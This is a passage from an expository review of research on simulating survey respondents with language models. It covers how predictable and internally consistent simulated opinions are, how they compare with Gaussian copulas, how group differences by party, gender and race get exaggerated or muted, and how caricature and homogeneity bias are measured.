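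Suchecki and Florès had no repeated interviews with the same people, so they corrected for noise in people's answers using a range of assumed reliabilities. The human R² rose from 0.19 to 0.27 at a reliability of 0.7, and to 0.38 at 0.5. They applied the same correction to GPT-5-mini, using its measured consistency between runs, and its R² rose from 0.73 to 0.88. For people to be as predictable as GPT-5-mini, human reliability would have to be about 0.22 on a typical question, meaning that more than three-quarters of the variance in people's answers would be noise. On interest in politics, the question where noise could most easily explain the gap, the required reliability was still only 0.33.

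Noise matters more when estimating how much variety is missing, because a simulation doesn't need to reproduce people's mistakes. At a reliability of 0.7, noise would make up 0.30 of the human variance, and stable differences between people with the same persona would make up about 0.51. GPT-5-mini's leftover variance is 0.147, but this includes variation between runs, and subtracting that leaves about 0.05. Even at a reliability of 0.5, the human figure would be about 0.31, six times the model's. These subtractions are approximate, partly because the model's two figures come from samples of different sizes, but moderate changes to them would not eliminate the difference.

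The study covers two models and one way of writing the prompt. Florès founded a company that sells synthetic samples, so he had little commercial reason to look for an unfavourable result.

### Opinions that fit together too neatly

If the same few details determine many answers, those answers will move together. Knowing some of a simulated person's opinions then makes the others easier to guess. Suchecki and Florès measured this with the participation ratio, which estimates how many independent patterns a set of answers contains. For M questions it equals

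participation ratio = M² / (M + 2S)

where S is the sum of the squared correlations over all pairs of questions. (The researchers calculated it from the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which gives the same number.) If the answers to 15 questions are unrelated, S is 0 and the ratio is 15. If every answer perfectly predicts all the others, the ratio is 1.

The ratio was 9.67 for people, 5.03 for Gemini and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini. Under the formula, these ratios imply a typical correlation between two questions, ignoring its sign, of about 0.20 for people, 0.38 for Gemini and 0.36 for GPT-5-mini. The models answered each question in a separate prompt, so they could not have produced this consistency by adjusting later answers to fit earlier ones.

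Political scientists use the term "constraint" for the connections among a person's opinions. The term comes from Philip Converse, who argued in 1964 that most citizens' opinions are only loosely connected and that the people with consistent ideologies are mostly those who follow politics closely. For example, a voter may want lower taxes and more spending on health care without feeling any contradiction.

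Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, tested for this looseness in 28 models, using 52 attitude questions from the 2024 General Social Survey. They measured constraint by the share of variance along the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of answers that varies most from person to person, and by a single figure combining the linear relationships among all the questions. Simulated respondents showed substantially more constraint than people. Holding the persona's traits constant reduced constraint far more among simulated respondents than among people, so the persona probably produced much of the excess. The simulations also exaggerated the main dimension of opinion and lost some of the weaker ones. If the main dimension runs from left to right, the simulations would include too few people who are conservative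 about abortion and liberal about welfare.

The size of the excess depends on the model and the survey. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, compared three models with people in American surveys. Answers on unrelated subjects, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated in the simulations as among people. The highest figure came from GPT-6.1-Sol, which answered all of a persona's questions in one reply, so it could have made its answers consistent with each other. For the other two models, the range was 1.6 to 3.2. Party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance in the simulations as among people, so this single attribute over-determined the simulated answers.

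These results differ from those in *Out of One, Many*, where GPT-3 did not make the associations between questions consistently too strong. This may be because each prompt contained eleven of the person's own answers, which already showed how that person's opinions fitted together, including any unusual combinations. GPT-3 was also a base model.

Overly consistent simulated responses can lead researchers to the wrong explanation for people's behaviour. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) describes a study by Choi and colleagues in which simulated respondents' willingness to share misinformation was too closely tied to whether they believed it. Regressions on the simulated data gave too much weight to attitudes and too little to people's social networks, which accounted for most of the association in the human data. A campaign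 based on the simulation would probably concentrate on correcting beliefs. The 2026 paper recommends treating a simulated pattern as a failure if it is cleaner than the human one.

### Language models compared with a Gaussian copula

A much simpler statistical model, the Gaussian copula, can produce artificial respondents whose opinions are correlated about as strongly as people's. It uses only the distribution of answers to each question and the correlations between questions, not what the questions mean. For each artificial respondent, software draws one number per question from a normal distribution with those correlations, then converts each number into an answer. If 30% of people chose the lowest option, numbers in the lowest 30% of the distribution become that option.

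Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, compared copulas with six language models on 100 questions from each of two surveys of Americans. They wanted to know whether each real person had a close counterpart among the simulated respondents. They measured the distance between two respondents as the average difference between their answers and found the nearest simulated respondent for every person. Their respondent coverage gap is

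coverage gap = D(person to nearest simulated respondent) / D(person to nearest other person)

where D is the 95th percentile of the distances. The measure therefore concentrates on people whom the simulation represents badly, without depending on the single worst case. A value of 1 means that the simulation covers people as well as a second human sample would. The main test compared 100 people with 100 simulated respondents who shared the same demographic attributes, and repeated this for hundreds of combinations of attributes.

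| Source of the artificial respondents | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second sample of people | 1.001 | 1.000 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.041 | 1.091 |
| Each answer drawn independently | 1.158 | 1.250 |
| Six language models | 1.199 to 1.275 | 1.277 to 1.370 |
| Language models after correcting each question's distribution | 1.126 to 1.150 | 1.178 to 1.232 |

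The third row comes from a deliberately crude method that drew each answer from the human distribution for that question, independently of the other answers. Its simulated respondents could hold combinations of opinions that hardly anyone holds, yet they covered people better than those of any of the six language models. This is partly because the language models had the wrong distribution of answers to individual questions. After the researchers corrected those distributions, the models did better than independent draws but worse than the copula.

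Some of the models produced respondents who were too typical. They stayed close to some real people and left others without a counterpart, as one would expect from over-determination. Three models had a different problem on the election survey, where some of their combinations of answers were unusually far from any real person's. Including all of a simulated respondent's earlier answers in the prompt narrowed the gap for every model. Replacing the OpenAI and Google models with higher-tier ones from the same companies narrowed it in three of four comparisons. Neither change brought any model's gap down to the copula's. Generating more respondents narrowed the gap only slowly. With 10,000 simulated respondents for every 100 people in the World Values Survey, three language models still had gaps of 1.09 to 1.13, while independent draws had reached 1.00.

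Kumagae and Kaneko also showed that a common check can miss this problem. Independent draws scored 0.994 on an existing measure of how well a simulation reproduces the relationships between questions, compared with 0.995 for two halves of the human sample. Shuffling the answers among the members of a demographic group doesn't change the score, so the measure can't detect whether the right answers belong to the same person.

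The copula had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers fitted it to the same people they used for scoring. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė ran a fairer test on their survey of Lithuanian employees. A copula fitted to other respondents scored 0.824 on their combined measure, and the best language model scored 0.813, a difference well within the margin of error. The copula matched the distributions of answers better, but the best models did as well as it did on correlations, so excess consistency may not affect every model and survey equally.

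*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of 37 models, found a clearer lead for the copula. A copula that used the same profile information as the language models, tested on people left out of the fitting, scored 0.929, compared with 0.814 for the best language model. However, copulas reproduce the distribution of each answer almost automatically, and without credit for that, the difference shrank from 0.115 to 0.044.

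A pollster who already has human answers to a set of questions can therefore use a copula to produce artificial respondents about as realistic as those from the best language models, or more so, at much lower cost. But a copula can't be used to simulate answers to questions that people haven't already been asked, and doing so is a main reason for using a language model.

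## Do simulations exaggerate the differences between groups?

A simulation can tie answers too closely to personas without widening the gaps between groups. Suppose party explains 20% of the variance in people's answers to a question. A simulation could keep the real gap between the parties but lose three-quarters of the variance within each party. Party would then explain half of the remaining variance (0.2 of 0.4). To find out whether a simulation exaggerates differences, researchers have to compare the simulated gaps with the real ones.

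*How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that Pew's digital twins tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups. Other simulations have shrunk these differences, sometimes almost to nothing.

### Political parties

Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) reports approval of President Trump by party for both people and twins. In the table, each party includes people who lean toward it.

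| Approve of Trump (%) | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People, February 2025 | 84 | 10 | 74 |
| People, January 2026 | 72 | 6 | 66 |
| Twins, January 2026 | 88 | 7 | 81 |
| People, April 2026 | 69 | 5 | 64 |
| Twins, April 2026 | 88 | 8 | 80 |

The twins overstated the gap by 15 points in January and 16 in April, almost entirely because they overstated Republican approval. Some of this error may come from outdated information rather than a stereotype, because Republican approval had fallen since early 2025 and the twins did not reflect the decline. The January twins' gap was 7 points wider than the real gap in February 2025, so outdated information could account for about half of January's excess.

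Old information is less likely to explain some of the other errors. Pew Research Center found that 95% of Republican twins had a favorable view of Israel, compared with 58% of real Republicans, and that 86% of Democratic twins called billionaires bad for the country, compared with 45% of real Democrats. In both cases, the simulation overstated how common the view was within the party. These figures don't establish the size of the simulated gap between the parties, because the other party's twins could have been wrong in the same direction.

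The twins probably made the parties look too similar on at least one question. Only 17% of all twins answered that it was acceptable for immigration officers to wear face coverings, compared with 38% of people. Pew traced much of the error to Republicans' twins, which were far less accepting of face coverings than Republicans themselves.

Exaggerated partisanship was already a concern with earlier models. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) cites the feeling-thermometer study by Bisbee and colleagues as evidence that language models overestimate both political polarization and partisans' certainty in their views. It also reports that ChatGPT's simulations got worse when the personas omitted party and ideology, so the party label is useful even if the model relies on it too much.

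Shor and colleagues tested many more models on 30 policy questions from the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of more than 17,000 Americans. Their paper is an unfinished draft, with 18 models mentioned in the abstract and about 30 listed in the tables. The models relied heavily on party for every issue, and there was much less evidence that they used other characteristics accurately.

The draft gives each model's median error across the 30 questions, which was larger for Republicans than for Democrats in all 31 models listed. The median across models was 28 points for Republicans and 12 for Democrats. Errors for the two parties often offset each other. Google's Gemma 2 27B, for example, had a median error of 6.5 points for the whole sample, but 27 points for Republicans and 10 for Democrats. A pollster using it for national figures would have little warning that its simulated Republicans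 were so unrealistic.

The researchers also placed each real and simulated respondent on a single scale that summarized their answers to all 30 questions. If their polarization figure is the percentage by which the simulated distance between the parties exceeds the human one, 26 of 27 models exaggerated that distance. The median excess was 120% for the models they classed as small and about 260% for both the large and commercial models. But a person who takes their party's side on every question gets a more extreme position on such a scale than one who takes it on most. Part of the excess may therefore come from simulated respondents' answers being too consistent with one another, rather than from wider gaps on individual questions.

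The larger and commercial models, whose simulated parties were so far apart, were also better at predicting individual answers. Accuracy for individuals can encourage exaggeration. Suppose 60% of one party and 40% of the other support a policy. A model that always gives the majority answer of the person's party will be right 60% of the time. A model that draws answers at random in the correct proportions will be right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). The first model makes each party unanimous and so produces a gap of 100 points, while the second produces the true gap of 20. Someone who chose between them by individual accuracy would pick the first.

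### A formula for exaggeration

The economists Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, proposed an account of human stereotypes that gives exaggeration a mathematical form. In their account, people who think about a group give too much weight to whatever is more common in that group than outside it. Psychologists call such a trait representative of the group, even if most members lack it. The share of group G that people believe to have trait t is

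believed share ∝ p(t | G) × [p(t | G) / p(t | not G)]^θ

where p(t | G) is the true share of the group with the trait, p(t | not G) is the true share of everyone else with it, and θ is the strength of the stereotype. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to rescale the results to add up to 1. At θ = 0, beliefs are accurate.

In the example of 60% and 40% support, let θ = 1. For the first party, the weight on support is 0.6 × (0.6 / 0.4) = 0.9, and the weight on opposition is 0.4 × (0.4 / 0.6) = 0.267. The believed share of supporters is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.267), or about 77%. The same calculation gives about 23% for the other party, so the believed gap is about 54 points, compared with a real gap of 20.

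If the parties are equal in size, average support is still 50% and the total variance is still 0.25. But party now explains 29% of the variance instead of 4%, and the variance within each party has fallen from 0.24 to 0.18. On yes-or-no questions like this one, exaggeration causes some flattening by itself, because members of a group disagree less as the group's support gets closer to 0% or 100%.

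For yes-or-no answers, the formula has a simpler form that makes it easy to test. The odds of an answer are the share who give it divided by the share who don't. Dividing one group's odds by the other's gives an odds ratio, and the formula predicts that

believed odds ratio = (true odds ratio)^(1 + 2θ)

For Trump's approval in January 2026, this gives a θ of about 0.12, which indicates a weak stereotype. With that θ, however, the formula predicts 80% approval among Republicans and 4% among Democrats, while the twins' figures were 88% and 7%. Representativeness pushes two groups in opposite directions, but the twins were too approving in both parties.

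The account has the opposite difficulty with another of Pew Research Center's examples. The twins of Hispanic adults were 97% likely to say they would follow the soccer World Cup at least somewhat, compared with 43% of Hispanic adults. With θ = 1, the formula could produce this error only if fewer than 2% of other Americans planned to follow the tournament. If a quarter of them did, θ would have to be about 4.6. The formula helps describe how a real difference can become exaggerated, but no single value of θ fits both cases.

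### Do people make the same mistake?

People also think the other party is more extreme than it is. Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, describe two studies of such errors among Americans. In a 2023 study by Braley and colleagues, partisans overestimated how willing the other party's members were to undermine democracy to help their own side. In a 2020 study by Moore-Berg and colleagues, partisans exaggerated how the other party's members felt about both parties.

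Real partisan differences can nevertheless be large. In a 2022 Pew survey that Kang and colleagues also used, Democrats and Republicans rated both parties on traits such as morality and intelligence. Their ratings of Democrats differed by 2.2 standard deviations, and their ratings of Republicans differed by a similar amount. A large gap in simulated answers to these questions would therefore not necessarily be an exaggeration.

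A faithful simulated Democrat should have a real Democrat's opinions and make a real Democrat's mistakes about Republicans. Kang and colleagues tested whether models reproduced how partisans see the other party. Personas that listed a few demographic facts, or stated them in a short biography, did so poorly. Much longer life stories, which base models had generated as interview transcripts, did considerably better, reducing the Wasserstein distance from the human answers by up to 87%. Models with short personas therefore do not simply copy the human error when they speak for a partisan.

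Whether simulated Republicans resemble the Republicans that Democrats imagine is a separate question. To test this, a researcher would need Republicans' own answers, Democrats' guesses about those answers, and simulated Republicans' answers to the same question. If the simulated answers were further from Republicans' own answers than the guesses were, the model would be less accurate than Democrats. Both Pew and Shor et al. compared simulations with people's own opinions. This shows that the models exaggerated, but not whether they exaggerated more than people would.

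### Gender

On gender, different models have made opposite errors on the same task. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, had models rate, as men and as women, how harmful each of 160 claims would be to certain groups if it were false. Some claims concerned abortion, where women in a small human sample expressed more concern than men. Others were plain facts, such as "A circle is round", or obvious falsehoods, on which men and women have no reason to differ.

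The table shows the average difference between simulated men and women, in points on the rating scale. The row for people is derived from the researchers' comparison of the models with their human sample.

| | Plain facts and falsehoods | Claims about abortion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | about 0 | about 0.95 |
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 0.25 | 2.09 |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 0.20 | 1.09 |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | 0.38 | 1.27 |
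| GPT-4 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Mistral Large | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| Amazon Titan | 0.19 | 0.30 |

Titan and all three versions of GPT-3.5 produced a gender difference on the plain facts where none exists. These differences are small, but the representativeness formula can't explain them. If a trait is equally common in both groups, the ratio in the formula is 1, and the believed shares are accurate whatever the value of θ. The word "man" or "woman" in the prompt must have changed the ratings for some other reason.

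On abortion, the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 more than doubled the difference found in people, while GPT-4 and Llama 3 almost eliminated it. GPT-4, Llama 3, Mistral and Titan also understated the difference between men and women on claims about Black Americans and about LGBTQ issues. All seven models received the same kind of persona and the same claims, so these opposite results must come from the models rather than from a difference between surveys.

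Neumann and colleagues suggest that the newer models may in effect be refusing, by giving ratings that do not differ by gender. Training that discourages stereotypes could cause this, though the researchers did not test that explanation. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 erred in both directions, overstating gender differences on entertainment and weather and understating them on illegal immigration and LGBTQ issues.

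The researchers also asked some of the models for an average or neutral opinion, without specifying a gender. An average of men's and women's views must lie between the two, but the models' neutral ratings did so for only about 20% of the combinations of model, prompt and topic. In the rest, the neutral rating was more extreme than the ratings for either gender. A model's account of the whole population may therefore contradict its account of the groups within it, and a researcher can detect this without human data.

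### Race, age and country

Pew Research Center's twins had an average error of 15.1 points for Black adults, compared with 13.9 for Hispanic, 13.5 for Asian and 12.5 for white adults. The error for Black adults reached 18.5 points in the March 2026 survey. Human percentages are noisier for smaller groups, but noise can explain little of the gap between groups. With 400 respondents and no weighting, the standard error of a percentage is at most 2.5 points, and adding noise of that size to errors averaging 12.5 points would raise the average by well under a point.

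The twins could have produced the larger error for Black adults either by exaggerating racial differences or by making Black adults' opinions too similar to everyone else's. The World Cup example is more suggestive of exaggeration because the error is in the direction of a familiar stereotype about Hispanic Americans.

The evidence is also unclear for people with an unusual combination of race and party. Shor and colleagues state that models do substantially worse for rarer groups such as Black Republicans, but their detailed table for GPT-3.5 does not support this. The mean error was 27 points for Black Republicans and 29 for white ones, so the model was bad at simulating Republicans of both races. Among Democrats, the error was larger for Black respondents (21 points) than for white ones (17). The sample contained only 121 Black Republicans, and other models may differ.

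Researchers have published less about age. Shor and colleagues' review cites a 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues in which models' opinions matched those of older adults especially poorly. But this could happen if a model gave everyone a younger person's opinions, which would make the simulated differences between age groups too small.

Models can draw a strong but mistaken contrast between income groups. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is DeepSeek a New Voice Among LLMs in Public Opinion Simulation?*, simulated 2,000 respondents to a Chinese survey from their gender, age, income and education. One question, with four answer options, was whether a rich person deserves better medical services. DeepSeek-V3 matched the answers of 54% of middle-income respondents but only 14% of low-income ones. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed similar drops, to 12% and 11%. Choosing at random would match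 about 25%, so these models must have linked low income to answers that most poorer respondents do not give.

Alibaba's Qwen2.5 matched 55% of the low-income respondents by giving the same answer for 99.89% of them. A little over half of these respondents must therefore have held that opinion, and the simulation left out almost everyone else. The 55% match doesn't show that the model simulates poorer people better.

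Simulations can exaggerate differences between countries with one model and understate them with another. In Suchecki and Florès's European simulations, country accounted for a smaller share of the explained variance in the models than among people, but the models' total explained variance was larger, so the share alone doesn't show the size of the national differences. Multiplying the published averages gives variance due to country, on the human scale, of roughly 0.06 among people, 0.09 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.04 for GPT-5-mini. Gemini therefore somewhat exaggerated national differences and GPT-5-mini somewhat understated them, although both models received the same personas.

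### When simulations mute differences

Simulations can also mute differences in more than one country at once. In *AI as Respondent*, Peng, Aassve and Cavalli (2026) used two surveys in which 5,186 people in China and 5,906 in the United States had rated descriptions of families that varied in features such as income, communication and respect in the community. The researchers gave the same descriptions to GPT-4, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 and two versions of DeepSeek, with personas matched to the real respondents.

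The models broadly reproduced which features of an ideal family people valued and in what order. But they rated harmony and respect too highly and understated the differences between demographic groups. The simulated ratings also varied less, with a variance of 1.1 to 2.1, compared with 2.4 to 2.6 among people. The models did not reproduce the pattern of differences between men's and women's ratings. A researcher using these simulations would conclude that men and women largely agree about what makes an ideal family.

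The question probably contributed to this result. Most people would tell a stranger that good communication is better than bad communication, and if a model gives nearly every persona this socially approved answer, the groups will differ little. On questions about Trump or billionaires, each party has its own expected answer, so a model that gives each persona the expected answer will widen the gap between the parties.

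Overall agreement also limits how much two groups can differ. If two groups of equal size together give an answer p percent of the time, and p is above 50, the gap between them can't exceed 2 × (100 − p) points. On trade with China, 98% of Pew's twins gave the same answer, so two equal groups of them could differ by at most 4 points.

Pew Research Center's *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026) shows how a model that tends to give extreme answers can exaggerate how strongly people hold their opinions and still hide the disagreement between groups. All of GPT-5.1's simulated respondents were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, compared with 69% of people and 70% of Claude Opus 4.6's simulated respondents. GPT-5.1's respondents also all said their side had been losing in politics, compared with 63% of people. Rounding aside, its Republicans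 and Democrats can't have differed on either question.

Exaggeration also depends on the persona, because a model can exaggerate a difference between groups only if the prompt indicates the person's group. The personas used by Pew Research Center and by Shor and colleagues had explicit party labels, and in both studies party differences were mostly too large. Peng and colleagues used demographic profiles for a question on which the politically expected answers are less obvious. More detail does not necessarily prevent exaggeration, since Pew's personas also included dozens of the person's earlier political answers. The order of the details can also change the results. When Shor and colleagues shuffled the same facts about 200 people in GPT-3.5's prompts, support for one proposed restriction on abortion ranged from 21% to 41%.

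Even with a clear party label, models don't always produce a wide gap between the parties. Qi and colleagues gave several models the party and ideology of 2,457 Americans and asked about abortion. GPT-4o made Democrats less liberal than they were, which tends to narrow the gap. It matched the answers of only 22% of Democrats but 60% of Republicans, while DeepSeek-V3 matched 65% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans. The larger errors for Republicans in the results from Pew and from Shor and colleagues are therefore common but not universal.

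Post-training probably accounts for some of the differences between models. In one comparison, base models shrank the gaps between groups, while post-trained models roughly doubled them. But GPT-4, which is also post-trained, almost removed the gender difference on abortion. Post-training could widen contrasts such as those between parties but suppress those that developers treat as harmful stereotypes, such as those between men and women. This explanation would fit most of these results, though not GPT-4o's on abortion. Testing it would require comparing party and gender gaps in the same models before and after post-training.

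## When does a simulated person become a caricature?

Researchers can measure the gap between two groups' survey answers on a scale and see whether a simulation has widened it, but posts, stories and self-descriptions have no such scale. If a simulated nonbinary person is asked about guitar music and writes about gender, there is no numerical answer to compare. Researchers who study free text therefore have to measure how far the persona has displaced the topic, or how similar the texts about one group are to each other.

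### How CoMPosT measures caricature

Myra Cheng, Tiziano Piccardi and Diyi Yang of Stanford University developed *CoMPosT* to identify caricatures. The name refers to the context, model, persona and topic of a simulation. To count as a caricature, a text must individuate the persona, meaning that it is distinguishable from what an unspecified person would write. It must also exaggerate the persona's defining traits at the expense of the topic.

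The method compares three sets of text from the same model, usually 100 texts each. The target set might contain posts by a nonbinary person about reading guitar music. The topic-only set keeps the topic but attributes the posts to "a person". The persona-only set specifies a nonbinary person but no topic, so it shows what the model writes about such a person by default.

To measure individuation, the researchers turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They train a classifier on 80% of the target and topic-only texts and test whether it can tell the two kinds apart in the remaining 20%. The sets are equal in size, so guessing would be 50% accurate.

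To measure exaggeration, they find the words that are significantly more common in the persona-only set than in the topic-only set, and the reverse. They average the embeddings of the words in each list and subtract the topic average from the persona average. The result is an axis that points from the topic towards the persona. The cosine similarity between a text and this axis runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when the text leans towards the persona. The final score is

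exaggeration = (target − topic-only) / (persona-only − topic-only)

where each term is the average similarity for that set. If the averages were 0.1 for the topic-only texts, 0.5 for the persona-only texts and 0.3 for the target texts, the score would be 0.5. A score of 0 means that the posts are as topical as an unspecified person's, and a score of 1 means that they might as well have had no topic.

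If individuation were the only criterion, every simulation in which the persona made a difference would count as a caricature. Suppose a simulated 80-year-old is asked about overcoming a fear of driving and writes posts about night vision and slower reactions. A classifier could easily separate these posts from an unspecified person's, but they are still about driving, so they are individuated without being exaggerated. Exaggeration alone isn't enough either, because if a model wrote the same melodramatic post for everybody, nobody would be recognizable in it.

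GPT-4's simulations of nonbinary guitarists met both criteria for caricature. One post described learning to read guitar music as an empowering journey beyond the limits of gender, and another advised readers to make music that reflected their authentic selves. When GPT-4 simulated a man, its posts praised a guide's clear explanations and easy steps.

### Which personas and topics scored worst

Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 in 2023 with 15 personas. In simulated forum posts, the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas had the highest average exaggeration scores. In simulated interviews, the nonbinary, Hispanic, 80-year-old, conservative and Middle Eastern personas scored highest. The man and woman personas had the lowest scores, and the Asian persona also scored fairly low.

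The classifier distinguished every persona from the unspecified person better than chance. In the interviews, its average accuracy was above 95% for every persona, partly because the interview answers varied less than the forum posts. Even a small difference between two sets of text is easy to detect if the texts within each set are nearly identical. High individuation can therefore reflect flattening as well as a large difference between personas.

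Broad, uncontroversial topics produced the most caricature, health most of all, followed by philosophy and religion. When the researchers made the health topic more specific in five steps, the caricature scores fell. A prompt containing only the topic "health" gives the model little to respond to, which may be why it relies more on the persona.

Controversial topics produced less caricature, especially for simulated liberals and conservatives. The score measures whether a post strays from its topic, so this result is compatible with the exaggerated party gaps in simulated surveys. A simulated conservative could take an extreme position on abortion and still score low if the post discussed only abortion.

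These results come from one 2023 model. A later project, *Shachi* (2025), reran the test with GPT-3.5-turbo, which is older than GPT-4, so it can't show whether newer models have improved. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) tested five newer open models with different measures and found that mostly the same groups fared worst. Simulated nonbinary people's self-descriptions varied least in meaning and had the most words that set them apart from the reference group. Among racial and ethnic groups, the models did worst with Middle Eastern and Hispanic people. The researchers rescaled the scores separately for each model, so the results rank the groups but don't show how far apart they were.

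Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, found that personas became harder to tell apart as their descriptions grew more complex, both in the models' internal representations and in the simulated behaviour.

### The words that set marked groups apart

*Marked Personas* (2023), by Cheng, Esin Durmus and Dan Jurafsky, introduced the word-counting approach that Lutz and colleagues used. The approach relies on markedness, the idea from linguistics that speakers tend to treat some identities as the default and name only the others. For example, a news story is more likely to mention that a surgeon is a woman than that a surgeon is a man.

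In this method, researchers first ask a model to imagine being, for example, an Asian woman and to describe herself. Software then compares the descriptions with those of an unmarked group, white people for race and men for gender, and lists the words that are significantly more common for the marked group. Researchers don't have to decide in advance which stereotypes to look for, and the method works for combined identities such as Asian women. *CoMPosT* builds its axis from similar word lists.

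The lists can reveal stereotypes that a test for negative language would miss. According to the survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025), Cheng's work found that GPT-4 often described Latina women as passionate, vibrant and curvaceous, and that its stories about Chinese people included kung fu. Each word may be a compliment, but repeating it across personas still makes the personas alike. Models also write more positively when they have more freedom to invent a persona. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025), the most detailed model-written personas were full of words such as "love", "proud", "family" and "community".

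*Marked Personas* also found that descriptions by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 contained more stereotypes than texts people had written from the same prompts. This is a demanding comparison because an earlier research team had collected the human texts to bring out racial stereotypes.

### Are texts about some groups more alike than others?

People tend to see socially subordinate groups as more uniform than dominant ones. Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024), in *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, tested whether ChatGPT's writing had the same bias. They asked it for 30-word texts in 13 formats, such as a biography or a horror story, about African, Asian, Hispanic and white American men and women. They collected 500 texts for each combination of format and group, 52,000 in all, and compared the embeddings of every pair of texts from the same prompt.

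The table shows how much more alike the texts about each group were, in standard deviations of the similarity scores.

| Group | Compared with | Extra similarity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| African Americans | White Americans | 0.33 |
| Asian Americans | White Americans | 0.31 |
| Hispanic Americans | White Americans | 0.18 |
| Women | Men | 0.037 |

If the scores roughly follow a normal distribution, a random pair of texts about African Americans would be more alike than a random pair about white Americans about 60% of the time. For women and men, the figure is 51%, close to the 50% that would mean no difference. These estimates are less certain than the paper's very small standard errors imply, because the researchers treated nearly 13 million pairs as independent observations even though each text appears in 499 of them.

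The overall differences by race and gender remained with six other ways of computing the embeddings, although the gender difference among Asian and white Americans sometimes changed direction. Shared subject matter explained part of the racial difference, because ChatGPT wrote about hardship more often when the character belonged to a minority. But the texts about minorities were still more alike when the researchers compared only stories about hardship, or only the other stories.

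Messi Lee, the first author, later obtained a much less stable result with Calvin Lai in *Probability of Differentiation Reveals Brittleness of Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models* (2024). They had GPT-4 complete prompts about 18 features of everyday situations with a single word or expression. They measured variety directly from the answers, as the probability that two randomly chosen completions differ:

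probability of differentiation = 1 − sum of p²

where p is the share of each completion. Across five studies, the bias changed greatly with the situation and the wording of the prompt. The earlier finding may therefore have come partly from the embedding model, which could itself represent texts about minorities as more similar than they are. Single words are also a narrow test, since two stories can differ in many ways that one word can't show.

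The bias reappeared in *Token Sampling Uncertainty Does Not Explain Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models* (Lee and Jeon, 2025), which compared stories about Black and white men and women from six newer models. In five models, stories about Black people were more alike than stories about white people, and in one the difference was reversed. Stories about women were more alike than stories about men in five models, with the difference reversed in a different model. In the three GPT-4 models, stories about white women were more alike than those about Black men, so gender mattered more than race, unlike in the first study. Lee and Jeon again measured similarity with embeddings, so their results do not answer the objection about the embedding model.

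They also tested whether stories about Black people or women were more alike because the models' next-token predictions were more certain for those groups. Certainty did not differ by gender in any of the models, and its differences by race were inconsistent. A model's next-token predictions could be equally uncertain for two groups even if its stories about one group used a narrower range of plots.

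### Exaggerated style and hostility in simulated social-media users

Caricature can also affect simulations of particular people. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues, 2025) used six models from the Gemini, Mistral and DeepSeek families to imitate 1,186 real X users who had posted about the 2024 US presidential election. The models replied to the same tweets those users had replied to. They received only a score for the user's political leaning in one version, and the user's name, bio and 30 earlier tweets in the other.

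The extra information made the simulated users more partisan. When DeepSeek imitated Republican-leaning users, the share of replies that a classifier labelled pro-Republican rose from about 45% to 95%. For politically neutral users, the share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13%. The models also overused some partisan emojis and hashtags. About 13% of human tweets contained an emoji and 4% a hashtag. DeepSeek used the rainbow emoji nearly 20 times as often as people did, and hashtags such as #MAGA up to 10 to 15 times as often. It slightly underused some other political hashtags.

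Hostility depended on the model and the prompt. An automatic classifier rated about 5% of the human replies as toxic. When the prompt gave only a political leaning, every model had a lower rate than the humans. When the prompt included the user's own tweets, toxicity increased, and Google's models exceeded the human rate. Most models' replies were also more toxic than the typical tweet in the prompt, so the models did not reflect the user's range of moods evenly.

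Nudo and colleagues conclude that the exaggeration comes from training rather than the prompts, but they didn't compare models at different stages of training. Their longer prompt told the model that the bio reflected the user's ideology and should guide its tone and priorities. A model that follows this instruction closely will express that ideology in every reply, whereas real partisans often reply with just a joke. The models also exaggerated partisanship to different degrees. With the longer prompt, the larger Gemini model came closest to the users' actual consistency.

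Simulated users can be too neutral as well as too hostile. In *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (2025), agents calibrated on real data still wrote in too neutral a style and drifted towards neutral positions. A simulated technology forum in *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) was more toxic on average than Voat, the real site it imitated. Its designers had used an uncensored model and given the personas a tendency towards toxicity, so the hostility was partly a design choice. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) extends *CoMPosT* to simulated social networks and identifies the instructions inside the personas, more than demographic labels, as the main cause of polarized networks. A split into hostile camps in such a network may therefore be an effect of the prompts.

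### Why exaggeration needs a human benchmark

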